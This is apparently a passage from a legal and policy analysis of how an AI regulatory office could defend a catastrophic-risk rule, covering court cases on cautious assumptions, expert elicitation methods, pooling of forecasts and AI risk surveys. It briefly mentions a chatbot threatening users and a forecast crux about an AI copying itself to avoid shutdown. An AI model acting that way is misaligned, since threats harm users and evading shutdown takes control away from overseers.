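The duty to answer objections seems worth keeping for those central to a rule, but courts should be slow to suspend a rule over a gap that the agency could fill in a few paragraphs. An AI office can't count on courts to show that restraint, but a good answer can be short. Most of the work is reading the comments and the office's own sources closely enough to find the few objections that could defeat the rule in court. An office with 180 days and a small staff would be wise to assign its best people to that reading before it starts writing.

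## Choosing cautious assumptions when experts disagree

Even after reading its comments carefully, the office will be left with objections that no evidence can yet settle. Suppose CAISI asks 200 volunteers with no training in biology to grow a harmless bacterium that stands in for a pathogen. Thirty of the 100 who can use a frontier model succeed, compared with 15 of the 100 who have only the internet. The laureate accepts these numbers but writes that a volunteer in a well-stocked laboratory is nothing like a terrorist in a garage. Nobody can ethically run the experiment that would show whether this difference matters.

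The office should distinguish between what it found, what it assumed and what it decided. It found that the model doubled the success rate, assumed that the model would help a real attacker about as much, and decided that the added chance of a rare disaster justified a rule.

Marsh supports the finding most directly, because the office's own specialists ran the test and can defend it. They may also have scientific reasons for the assumption. But expertise in biology can't settle whether the office should prefer an assumption because it is safer, or how much risk the country should accept. The office must have a basis in the statute for those choices and explain them openly. Courts have discussed them most fully in a case about benzene and a case about whales, which at first seem to conflict.

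### A limit on benzene

Heavy exposure to benzene, an industrial chemical and an ingredient of gasoline, causes leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence that exposure at or below 10 caused leukemia. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 parts per million. But all three had probably handled other suspect chemicals, and Dow had found no leukemia deaths among workers who breathed much more benzene.

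OSHA filled this gap with a standing policy on carcinogens, which was to presume that no dose was safe unless someone proved otherwise and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. An industry witness had calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA refused to rely on that figure and gave no estimate of its own. It expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment alone to meet the limit.

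The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the limit 5–4 in Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute (1980), the Benzene case. Justice Stevens, who later wrote Marsh, wrote for a plurality, as no opinion had a majority. The statute let OSHA issue standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people accept the risks of driving and breathing city air. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk at 10 parts per million and that a lower limit would reduce it. In his view, OSHA had to show that such a risk was more likely than not, but it had instead told industry to prove there was none.

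Stevens then explained how OSHA could meet this burden without waiting for deaths. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, he wrote, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing gasoline vapor will be fatal. OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability or come close to scientific certainty. It could interpret the data using conservative assumptions, and risk protecting workers too much, if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported those assumptions. In a footnote, he agreed with the dissenters that although the agency needs evidence for the size of a risk, calling that risk "significant" is largely a policy judgment.

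Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Lewis Powell, who supplied a fourth vote for most of the rest, wrote separately that OSHA could rely on the weight of expert opinion if it could not quantify the risk. He also thought the costs had to bear a reasonable relationship to the benefits. The four dissenters would have upheld the limit, so Stevens's passage on conservative assumptions probably understates how much caution that Court would have accepted.

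OSHA continued to regulate carcinogens after the decision. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* (1986), the D.C. Circuit applied the Benzene test to ethylene oxide, a gas hospitals use to sterilize equipment. The court upheld OSHA's long-term limit but ruled that the record did not support the agency's refusal to add a short-term one. In 1987 OSHA again set the benzene limit at 1 part per million, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

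### Lobster gear and right whales

The other case, before the D.C. Circuit, concerned the North Atlantic right whale. About 368 were left when the court took it up. Most that die are hit by ships or tangled in fishing gear. The National Marine Fisheries Service had to judge whether the federal lobster fishery was likely to jeopardize the species. From 2010 to 2018, investigators had traced only two deaths or serious injuries to American gear. But they could not trace most entanglements to any country, and the Service believed that most deaths went unseen. It made assumptions about the missing data and estimated that the lobster and crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade.

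The Service openly chose pessimistic values to project the whale population. It wrote that it had used the "worst case scenario," so its model "very likely" overstated the chance of a decline. When commenters objected, it replied that Congress wanted it to give whales the benefit of the doubt, citing one sentence in a 1979 congressional report. It then required weaker ropes and seasonal closures, at a cost to lobstermen of $50 million to $90 million over six years.

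In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel ruled against the Service. Judge Douglas Ginsburg read "likely" in the Endangered Species Act to mean more likely than not. He also wrote that the Act requires the best available data, not the most pessimistic. He added that Congress knows how to ask for caution and did so in the Clean Air Act, which requires air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

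Ginsburg's other reasons would apply even under a statute that favored caution. The Service's lawyers argued in court that it had discretion to be cautious, but the Service had told commenters that it had no choice. It had also said in 2019 that the Act did not require worst-case assumptions, and it had not explained why its position changed. He added that "worst-case scenarios lie on all sides", since fishing towns could lose thousands of jobs. The D.C. Circuit canceled the Service's opinion on the lobster and crab fisheries and sent the fishing rule back.

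The ruling seems to leave the Service some room to use predictive models to protect endangered species, although *Turning Tides*, a 2024 article in Ecology Law Quarterly, argues that it does not. Ginsburg promised deference to predictions that the Service makes with accepted scientific methods, and he did not demand calculated probabilities where none are possible. But he also wrote that if uncertainty made any reasoned prediction impossible, the Service had to disregard the possible harm, because its own regulations covered only effects that were "reasonably certain to occur". That rule is severe for a species with so much missing data.

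### How far the two decisions agree

In both cases, the agency relied on a presumption instead of making a finding that the statute required. OSHA presumed danger at any dose, and the Service presumed that unknown facts would be bad for whales. Stevens rejected OSHA's presumption, just as Ginsburg rejected the Service's. The Benzene case therefore supports caution less than its line about reputable scientific thought suggests when quoted alone.

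The assumptions that Stevens would have allowed also differ from the Service's. Some reputable scientists think that a single molecule of a carcinogen can start a cancer, whereas the Service said its own projection was very likely wrong. An agency can more easily defend a cautious assumption that some of its experts believe than one that none of them believe.

The two statutes also required different findings. OSHA had to show that a significant risk more likely than not existed, while the Service had to judge whether jeopardy itself was more likely than not. Suppose the Commerce office is 60 percent confident that a model creates at least a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. That could satisfy the Benzene test, even though the attack will almost certainly not happen this year. It would fall far short under the Endangered Species Act.

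The two opinions still partly conflict. Both statutes required the agencies to use the best available evidence or data. Stevens read that requirement as permission to lean toward safety when the science is unsettled, while Ginsburg read it as a reason not to. Ginsburg refused to let the Service routinely pick the higher-risk value from a plausible range, which is close to what Stevens would have let OSHA do. An office could fairly argue that OSHA's statute protects workers more strongly, and that the Service was acting as a scientific adviser, not a policymaker. But a judge who distrusts precaution could still follow Ginsburg, especially on the D.C. Circuit, where his opinion is binding precedent.

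The White House has sided with Ginsburg. Its 2025 executive order on agency science, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, cites the whale case as an abuse. The order lets agencies rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions only if the law requires them or they are "otherwise pertinent" to the decision. The second exception could cover a great deal. The order also lets agency heads decide whether it applies to national security functions, which might include parts of an AI rule.

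### The science charade

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that agencies often hide choices of this kind. Researchers can count the nasal tumors in mice that breathe a lot of formaldehyde, but they cannot measure what a little formaldehyde does to people. An agency that sets a limit has to fill that gap with a policy choice. Wagner found that agencies tended to exaggerate how much of the answer came from science to avoid being held accountable for their policy choices.

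Some agencies did this by accident and others on purpose, and Wagner thought the system rewarded it. A limit that looks scientific attracts less political criticism and more deference from judges. But experts then spend years arguing about incomplete data, and the public cannot follow the debate, though it could have joined one about acceptable risk. Wagner wanted the law to make agencies separate science from policy, and courts to check that they had done so accurately.

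Her argument appealed to industry too. In *The Reverse Science Charade*, Conrad (2003), writing as a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, called her article one of the decade's most significant on environmental regulation. An agency can also do the opposite and disguise a factual question as a policy one. The office would be doing this if it called the volunteers' success rate a "policy judgment" to avoid answering a criticism of its statistics.

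Presenting a policy choice as a scientific finding weakens an agency's answer to skeptics, mainly because it lets them argue about the evidence, where they are strong. If the office writes that "the science shows" that the model would help terrorists, the laureate only has to point out that nobody tested terrorists. The office then loses the argument in public, and perhaps in court, although its decision might have been sensible. The office could instead write that the test involved volunteers, that two of its three biologists thought the result would carry over, and that it would rather risk an unnecessary rule than an epidemic. The laureate could still disagree, but could not refute this by showing that the evidence is incomplete.

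An agency that hides a policy choice when it writes a rule also cannot use that choice later to defend the rule in court. The Service had presented its choice as a command from Congress rather than as science, and it too could not rely on the choice in court.

Hiding its pessimistic assumptions would not have made them lawful in the whale case, because the statute did not allow them, and the lobstermen had already criticized them. An agency's lawyer might still reasonably worry about candor, since the Service admitted that it was being pessimistic and the judges quoted the admission against it. When a statute does not permit caution, an agency that admits to being cautious will reveal the legal weakness sooner, but the weakness exists whether or not the agency admits it.

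### "Foreseeable and material risk"

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which the US House of Representatives has not passed, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to one of the listed disasters. The test is whether there is a risk, as it was under OSHA's statute, not whether harm is likely. The D.C. Circuit has read similar language generously. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1976 decision on lead in gasoline, the statute let the EPA act if emissions "will endanger" health. The judges called it a precautionary statute, under which the agency should act before the harm happens.

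But the July definition does not mention a margin of safety or tell the Under Secretary to resolve doubts in favor of the public. After the whale case, a developer would argue that the office cannot resolve doubts that way without such language. The office should therefore avoid a general presumption of danger and defend each cautious assumption separately.

When applied to the volunteers, the definition separates fairly well into questions of fact, assumption and policy. It is a question of fact whether the model gave help that people could not get elsewhere, which matters because the definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. The office would have to assume that the help would carry over to an attacker, and it would need qualified biologists who believe this. Once a court has decided what "material" means, it is largely a policy judgment whether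 the resulting risk is material, as with "significant" in the Benzene case.

The office should say, at least roughly, what it means by "material". Stevens's one-in-a-thousand example is a poor guide by itself, because it concerned the chance that one person would die. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack means one expected death every 20 years if the attack would kill 50 people, but 1,000 expected deaths a year if it would kill a million. The lowest probability that counts as material therefore has to depend on the size of the harm, and the office would need to explain how.

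### Caution on one side of the balance

The bill's test for adequate mitigation makes cautious assumptions harder to justify because it weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk. If the agency overestimates the risk, it can end up forbidding a model that does more good than harm.

Small amounts of caution also multiply. Suppose the office's best estimate is a 10 percent chance that somebody attempts a biological attack in a given year, a 5 percent chance that the model's help makes the attempt succeed, and a 20 percent chance that a successful attack causes a major epidemic:

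0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

If the office doubles each number to be safe, the result is eight times as large:

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.008

If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss rises from $1 billion a year to $8 billion. A model with $5 billion in yearly benefits would pass under the best estimates but fail under the cautious ones. No single assumption is extreme, but together the three doublings change the decision. A skeptical office could instead halve each best estimate, which would cut the expected loss to $125 million.

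To deal with this, the office could first publish the result using its best estimates, then show which assumptions would change it. If it still wanted a margin of safety, it could add one at the end and state its size. The July text gives some support for a margin because mitigation must be adequate to "ensure" that the benefits outweigh the risk. A developer would answer that the same sentence refers to "anticipated" benefits and to the probability of both benefits and risks, which suggests that the estimates should be realistic. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and after Loper Bright a judge would choose between them.

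### How much evidence to wait for

These legal questions involve a deeper dispute about how much evidence any AI rule should need. Researchers could accept the volunteers' results and still disagree about whether to act this year.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn against setting the standard of evidence too high. They accept that evidence is indispensable but think the existing evidence is biased toward harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger's record looked reassuring after nine successful missions, but it exploded on its tenth. AI companies also control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023.

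Casper and colleagues also compare current calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry's defenders. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and similar language from members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is weak evidence about AI itself, because people would also call for more evidence of a danger that turned out to be imaginary.

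Casper and colleagues criticize, among others, an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, who argue that a risk should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". This claim is narrower than a demand for proof before any rule. Casper and colleagues find the article's proposed next steps too vague and object that it did not list five authors' industry ties.

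The International Center for Law and Economics, a research organization that applies economics to law, recommends "strategic forbearance" in comments to the White House science office. This means enforcing existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while regulators wait and collect evidence about AI. Waiting avoids the risk of imposing costs that nobody can recover, and regulators can still write a rule later. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open "option value".

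An example shows when this argument works. Suppose a rule would cost $2 billion this year, and a study due in a year will show whether the danger is real. The office puts the chance that it is real at 10 percent. If the danger would do $10 billion of harm in a year without the rule, the expected harm from waiting is $1 billion. That is less than the rule would cost, so the office should wait. If it would do $50 billion of harm, the expected harm rises to $5 billion, and the office should act. Waiting loses its value if the study never arrives.

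The two sides disagree mainly about that last possibility. ICLE expects regulators to learn by watching companies use AI, with the help of pilot programs and conditional approvals. Casper and colleagues think companies will withhold the most useful information unless the law requires them to share it. They therefore separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. When an agency knows little about a risk, it has good reason to require tests and records but not to ban a product.

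ICLE's main precedent supports part of this answer. A 2004 law encouraged private spaceflight by barring the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people on board until a set date, except after a serious incident. Congress has repeatedly postponed that date. ICLE credits the law with helping to build a reusable rocket industry. But the agency still licensed launches, investigated accidents and protected people on the ground, and passengers had to accept the risks in writing. The possible victims of an engineered pathogen are more like the people on the ground than the passengers.

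If Congress passed the bill, it would settle part of this dispute for the Commerce office. The July text orders rules within 180 days, so the office could not adopt ICLE's whole strategy even if it found the economics convincing. It could still use ICLE's argument to decide how strict the rules should be. Rules that require model testing and reporting of the results would produce the evidence both sides want, while a demanding limit based on the volunteers alone would be much harder to defend.

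Stevens similarly suggested that OSHA could have set a benzene limit of 5 parts per million and still required medical tests for workers exposed to less, to learn whether its assumptions were right. The July text would require the Under Secretary to review the rules for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year, and ICLE wants AI rules to expire unless regulators renew them. The office could use the yearly review to repeat the volunteer test on newer models and with harder laboratory tasks. It could also say in the first rule which results would lead it to drop the assumption that the laureate disputes.

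## Measuring expert disagreement for the record

The agreement of two out of three biologists is weak support for assuming that a volunteer in a laboratory resembles a terrorist in a garage, and the laureate will ask how the office chose the three. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' probability judgments and their reasons, could give the office firmer support. It would give a judge a written account of how far qualified people disagree, on which points and why, though it can't establish who is right. Federal agencies have used it for decades on earthquakes and air pollution, where they also had to act on incomplete evidence.

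### The nuclear regulator's procedure for earthquakes

A nuclear plant in the eastern United States may have to withstand an earthquake stronger than any that instruments have recorded nearby. In the 1980s, two large studies asked experts how likely such earthquakes were. The experts disagreed, and the average results of the two studies also differed a lot. In one study, a single expert expected much stronger shaking than the others did, which raised that study's average.

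The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Energy Department and the power industry's research institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to design a better method. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the current edition, defines four levels of study, each more complex and expensive than the last. Level 3, which has one team of evaluators and three workshops, is a common choice for nuclear plants. An AI office could use a Level 3 study to estimate how much a frontier model raises the chance that a biological attack succeeds.

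The office would begin by choosing people for separate roles. Evaluators, whom the guidelines call the technical integration team, study all the evidence and decide how much weight each interpretation deserves. Proponents argue for one interpretation, while resource experts explain a data set without arguing for anything. A peer review panel follows the study from the start, so it can object while the team still has time to change course. The laureate and Bengio would be natural proponents, but neither would assign the weights. The common complaint that every leading AI researcher has already taken a side matters less under this procedure, because the office wants committed advocates as proponents and needs only a handful of less committed people as evaluators.

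At the first workshop, participants identify the issues that matter most and the data available on them. CAISI would present its volunteer test, and someone who had studied past attacks would explain why most of them failed. At the second workshop, proponents defend rival models and the evaluators question them. The laureate would have to say which steps in making a weapon a model can't help with, and a concerned expert would have to explain why a garage is good enough. The evaluators then build a provisional model and calculate which disagreements change its result. At the third workshop, they review those calculations before settling the weights. Finally, they write down what they considered and why they weighted it as they did, and the review panel gives its own written verdict.

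The evaluators are supposed to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range extends to the most extreme values that a competent expert could defend. The original 1997 guidelines referred to the views of the "informed technical community", which could be read as calling for a poll of experts. Under the newer wording, evaluators can give real weight to a well-supported view that only one expert holds and no weight to a popular view without support.

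Seismologists can extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones because small earthquakes are common and earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. Nobody knows a comparable rule for AI incidents. A Level 3 study also usually takes years, so an office with 180 days could at most run a study at one of the simpler levels for its first rule and start a fuller one for later revisions.

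### Twelve experts on fine particles

The EPA's best-known elicitation concerned deaths from fine particles, which are soot and other pollution small enough to lodge deep in the lungs. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the dollar benefits in several of its analyses of air pollution rules, so an error in the death estimate could greatly change the total. EPA's *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes how a contractor interviewed 12 experts for about eight hours each.

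Other researchers nominated the experts, which limited the agency's influence over who took part. Eight were epidemiologists, three were toxicologists and one came from medicine. They met in January 2006 to discuss the evidence and the questions, and each received the same briefing book before the interviews. In June they met again and saw everyone's answers without names attached. The organizers did not push for agreement. Four experts made revisions afterward, but only one changed any numbers in his estimate of the effect.

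The main question was how much annual adult deaths would fall if average fine-particle levels fell by one microgram per cubic meter of air. Each expert gave a median and four other points to show the uncertainty around it. The medians ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 percent, or roughly 17,000 to 38,000 fewer deaths a year out of about 2.4 million. Ten experts thought it at least 90 percent likely that the particles cause deaths, while the other two said 70 and 35 percent. Seven of the twelve gave estimates that assumed the particles do cause deaths, so anyone using those estimates has to scale them down for the chance that they don't. For the expert at 35 percent, that removes about two-thirds of the expected benefit.

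The report charts all twelve answers separately, labeled A to L, so a reader can see the two doubters, which an average would not have shown. The report also names the participants without revealing who gave which answer, which probably made it easier for them to be frank.

The experts' medians differed by little more than a factor of two, partly because the experts relied mainly on the same two long-running studies of American adults. Their twelve judgments were therefore not independent confirmations. Some of the experts had also led those studies, so a critic could have objected that they were grading their own work. The EPA had the method checked as well. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarizes comments from six outside reviewers.

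The EPA wrote that it intended the findings only to describe uncertainty in its benefit estimates. An AI office might also use an elicitation mainly to estimate what its rule would achieve, and base its finding of danger on tests. The office would need to plan early, because preparing the questions for the particle study took more than a year, and the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires White House clearance before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people outside the government.

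### Weighting experts by their record

An agency could give more weight to experts who have judged similar questions well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the standard method for this, called the classical model. Each expert answers a set of test questions whose answers the organizers know or will soon know. For every question, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. The true answer should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time and above the high value 5 percent of the time, with 45 percent on each side of the middle in between. Cooke then gives each expert a weight:

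w = C × I if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

I stands for informativeness, meaning how much narrower the expert's ranges are than a flat spread over all plausible values. C stands for calibration, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would score at least as badly by chance. For N questions, the usual approximation is:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here the pᵢ are the four expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), the sᵢ are the expert's actual shares, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The cutoff α excludes badly calibrated experts.

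Suppose two biologists each answer ten test questions. For Anna, one true answer falls below her low value, four fall in the lower middle, five in the upper middle and none above her high value, so C is about 0.68. For Ben, three fall below, two in each middle part and three above, so C is about 0.002. Even if Ben's answers are twice as informative, he gets about half a percent of the total weight, and with a cutoff of 0.05 for C he gets none. Experts gain little weight by sounding sure, because calibration falls steeply when they are wrong too often.

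Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 by calculating the experts' weights from some of the test questions and checking the results on the others. By their measure, weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 26 of 33 studies.

Test questions are hard to find for AI risk. Volcano experts can be tested on measurements from past eruptions, but nobody can grade forecasts of human extinction. The office could ask experts to predict how many volunteers will succeed in CAISI's next test, or how many security flaws a new model will find. Their accuracy would help it choose whom to trust about next year's models. The developer's lawyers would point out that it is much weaker evidence of who is right about a catastrophe in 2050.

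### Getting the two sides to talk

If the office can't weight the experts, it might hope they will persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried this in April and May 2023. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, reports that 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts whom staff at the project's funder and members of the effective altruism community had suggested.

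At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Many participants said that even these small changes were not due to arguments they heard during the project.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's case well. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The groups agreed on some questions that people often assume divide them. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

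The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the exercise in a scientific journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

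The institute recruited people who disagreed strongly, so an agency should not treat these medians as the views of the field. It could still learn from how they disagreed. The skeptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. An agency is therefore more likely to answer their objections with a record of test results than with a record of arguments about superintelligence.

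### Pooling 0.1 percent and 20 percent

Suppose the office's own elicitation ends much the same way, with skeptics at 0.1 percent and concerned experts at 20 percent. If it wants a single number, it has to choose a formula. The simple average is:

(0.001 + 0.20) / 2 ≈ 0.10

The main alternative averages the odds, multiplying them and taking the square root. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they are about 0.001 for the skeptics and 0.25 for the concerned experts:

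√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.016

Converted back to a probability, that is about 1.6 percent, less than a sixth of the simple average. The gap matters because each formula is sensitive to a different camp:

| Skeptics | Concerned experts | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 20% | 2.5% |

When the skeptics become ten times more confident, the simple average hardly moves, so they could fairly complain that the office asked for their view and then ignored it. The geometric mean changes a lot, but a single skeptic who answers "one in a trillion" can pull it close to zero.

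Statisticians can defend both the simple average and the geometric mean. The simple average makes sense if the office thinks one camp is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all the experts are making noisy estimates of the same thing and their errors tend to be multiples, such as ten times too high or too low. If all the experts update on the same new evidence, the geometric mean also gives the same answer whether the office pools their estimates before or after the update. These arguments don't settle which formula suits a dispute between two schools of thought.

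The choice between the simple average and the geometric mean could decide a case under the July FRONTIER text, which weighs benefits against risk. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, the expected loss is $100 billion under the simple average and about $16 billion under the geometric mean, so the model would pass only under the geometric mean. An office that used either formula would have to explain its choice in the final rule, and calling the formula standard would be a poor explanation because both are standard.

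Reporting the camps separately is probably safer. The office could write that the model fails under one camp's estimate of 20 percent and passes under the other's estimate of 0.1 percent, that the result changes at 5 percent, and then explain why it chose to act anyway. The policy choice would be explicit and subject to the limits on cautious assumptions, but the office would not have to defend a number that none of its experts believes.

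### What a larger panel forecast in 2026

The institute now surveys a much larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes regular surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and the public. The most relevant round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the panel considered an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under both slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The overall medians come from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

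| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts therefore disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve. An expert who doubts that it will improve quickly can give a low risk estimate without thinking that very capable AI would be safe.

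The panel's answers about smaller disasters would be more useful to the office. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent. Most of the skeptics in the 2023 exercise were superforecasters, so forecasters can evidently doubt that AI will cause extinction and still expect disasters near the size in the bill.

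The office could not copy the 62 percent directly into a finding, because the panel and the bill count different incidents. The bill sets its property damage threshold at $1 billion, a hundredth of the panel's figure, but it counts only incidents of three listed kinds that involve a frontier model. The panel's forecasters most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If an ordinary program misjudged the load on a power grid, the incident could meet the panel's criteria but not the bill's.

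The panel's first report also had a wording problem. Experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but the report presented their estimates as the probability of each outcome. These are different because an expert might be certain that 23 percent of colleagues will choose "rapid". Readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report. An office would find it harder to correct the same mistake in a final rule.

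The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun asking AI models for forecasts. In September, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. Individual forecasts ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, so these numbers deserve some attention. But the developers that the rule would regulate trained these models, so an office would do better to use the forecasts to check its experts than to replace them.

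### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

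AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. In 2025, the median forecast of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem. Forecasts on more cautious questions were no better. In a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, experts expected that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model had reached 3.1 hours three days before the survey closed.

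Some forecasts on the concerned side predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. That fits the argument that AI spreads slowly even when it improves quickly.

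Given this record, the office has good reason to discount a comment that assumes AI will stay weak for another decade. It has much less reason to prefer the concerned experts' probability of catastrophe, because all of these forecasts were about what AI would do or how much revenue it would produce, and nobody has scored enough forecasts of serious harm to rank the forecasters. An expert can be right that models will soon find thousands of security flaws but wrong about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

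The office could start building the missing record itself. In its first elicitation, it could ask every expert to forecast the result of the next volunteer test, the number of serious incidents that developers will report in a year, and the share of attempted AI-assisted attacks that succeed. By the yearly review in the July text, the office would have graded answers, some of them about harm, and real test questions for Cooke's formula, on which the laureate might do very well.

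## When an agency sides with the skeptics or changes sides

The laureate could also win without a good forecasting record if voters elect a president who agrees that AI catastrophe is fiction. A new Under Secretary at the Commerce office might then want to weaken or repeal the testing rule. The Administrative Procedure Act defines rulemaking to include amending and repealing rules, so the office would have to follow the same steps it took to issue the rule. This time, many of the significant comments would come from the concerned experts.

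In State Farm, the seatbelt case, carmakers tried to avoid this result by arguing that a court should review the repeal of a safety rule as lightly as a decision never to write one. The Supreme Court disagreed and reviewed the repeal as it would a new rule. An agency can't easily avoid that review by suspending a rule instead. EPA suspended limits on methane leaks from oil and gas sites for 90 days while it reconsidered them. In Clean Air Council v. Pruitt (2017), the D.C. Circuit treated the suspension as a change to the rule and struck it down.

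Under Marsh, a skeptical agency may also rely on its own qualified experts who doubt the danger, even if a judge finds Bengio more persuasive. But if it answered Bengio only with "our experts see no serious risk", it would repeat the Federal Communications Commission's mistake over radio waves and memory.

### What FCC v. Fox requires

The leading case on changes of agency policy is about swearing on television. For decades the Federal Communications Commission had generally taken no action against broadcasters for a single expletive. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore once at the Golden Globes, the Commission announced that one such word could be indecent, and later applied that view to two awards shows on Fox. A federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had not justified the change.

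In FCC v. Fox Television Stations (2009), the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4. Justice Scalia wrote that an agency must show that it knows it is changing course and must give good reasons for the new policy. It doesn't have to convince a court that those reasons are better than the old ones. But it must give a more detailed explanation in some cases, such as when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the earlier ones or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

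The Commission had little evidence that hearing an occasional expletive harms children. Scalia did not fault the Commission for this, because nobody could run a study that shielded some children from all bad language for years. An AI office on either side could cite that passage when nobody can run the relevant experiment. The passage would help much less if the office's predecessor had run the experiment and published the results.

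Two later cases show when the extra duty applies. In 2010, under a new president, EPA removed an exemption that had let some homeowners skip precautions against lead dust during renovations. Builders complained that the agency had no new facts. The D.C. Circuit upheld the change in National Association of Home Builders v. EPA (2012) because EPA had only reconsidered which policy was better, using the facts it already had.

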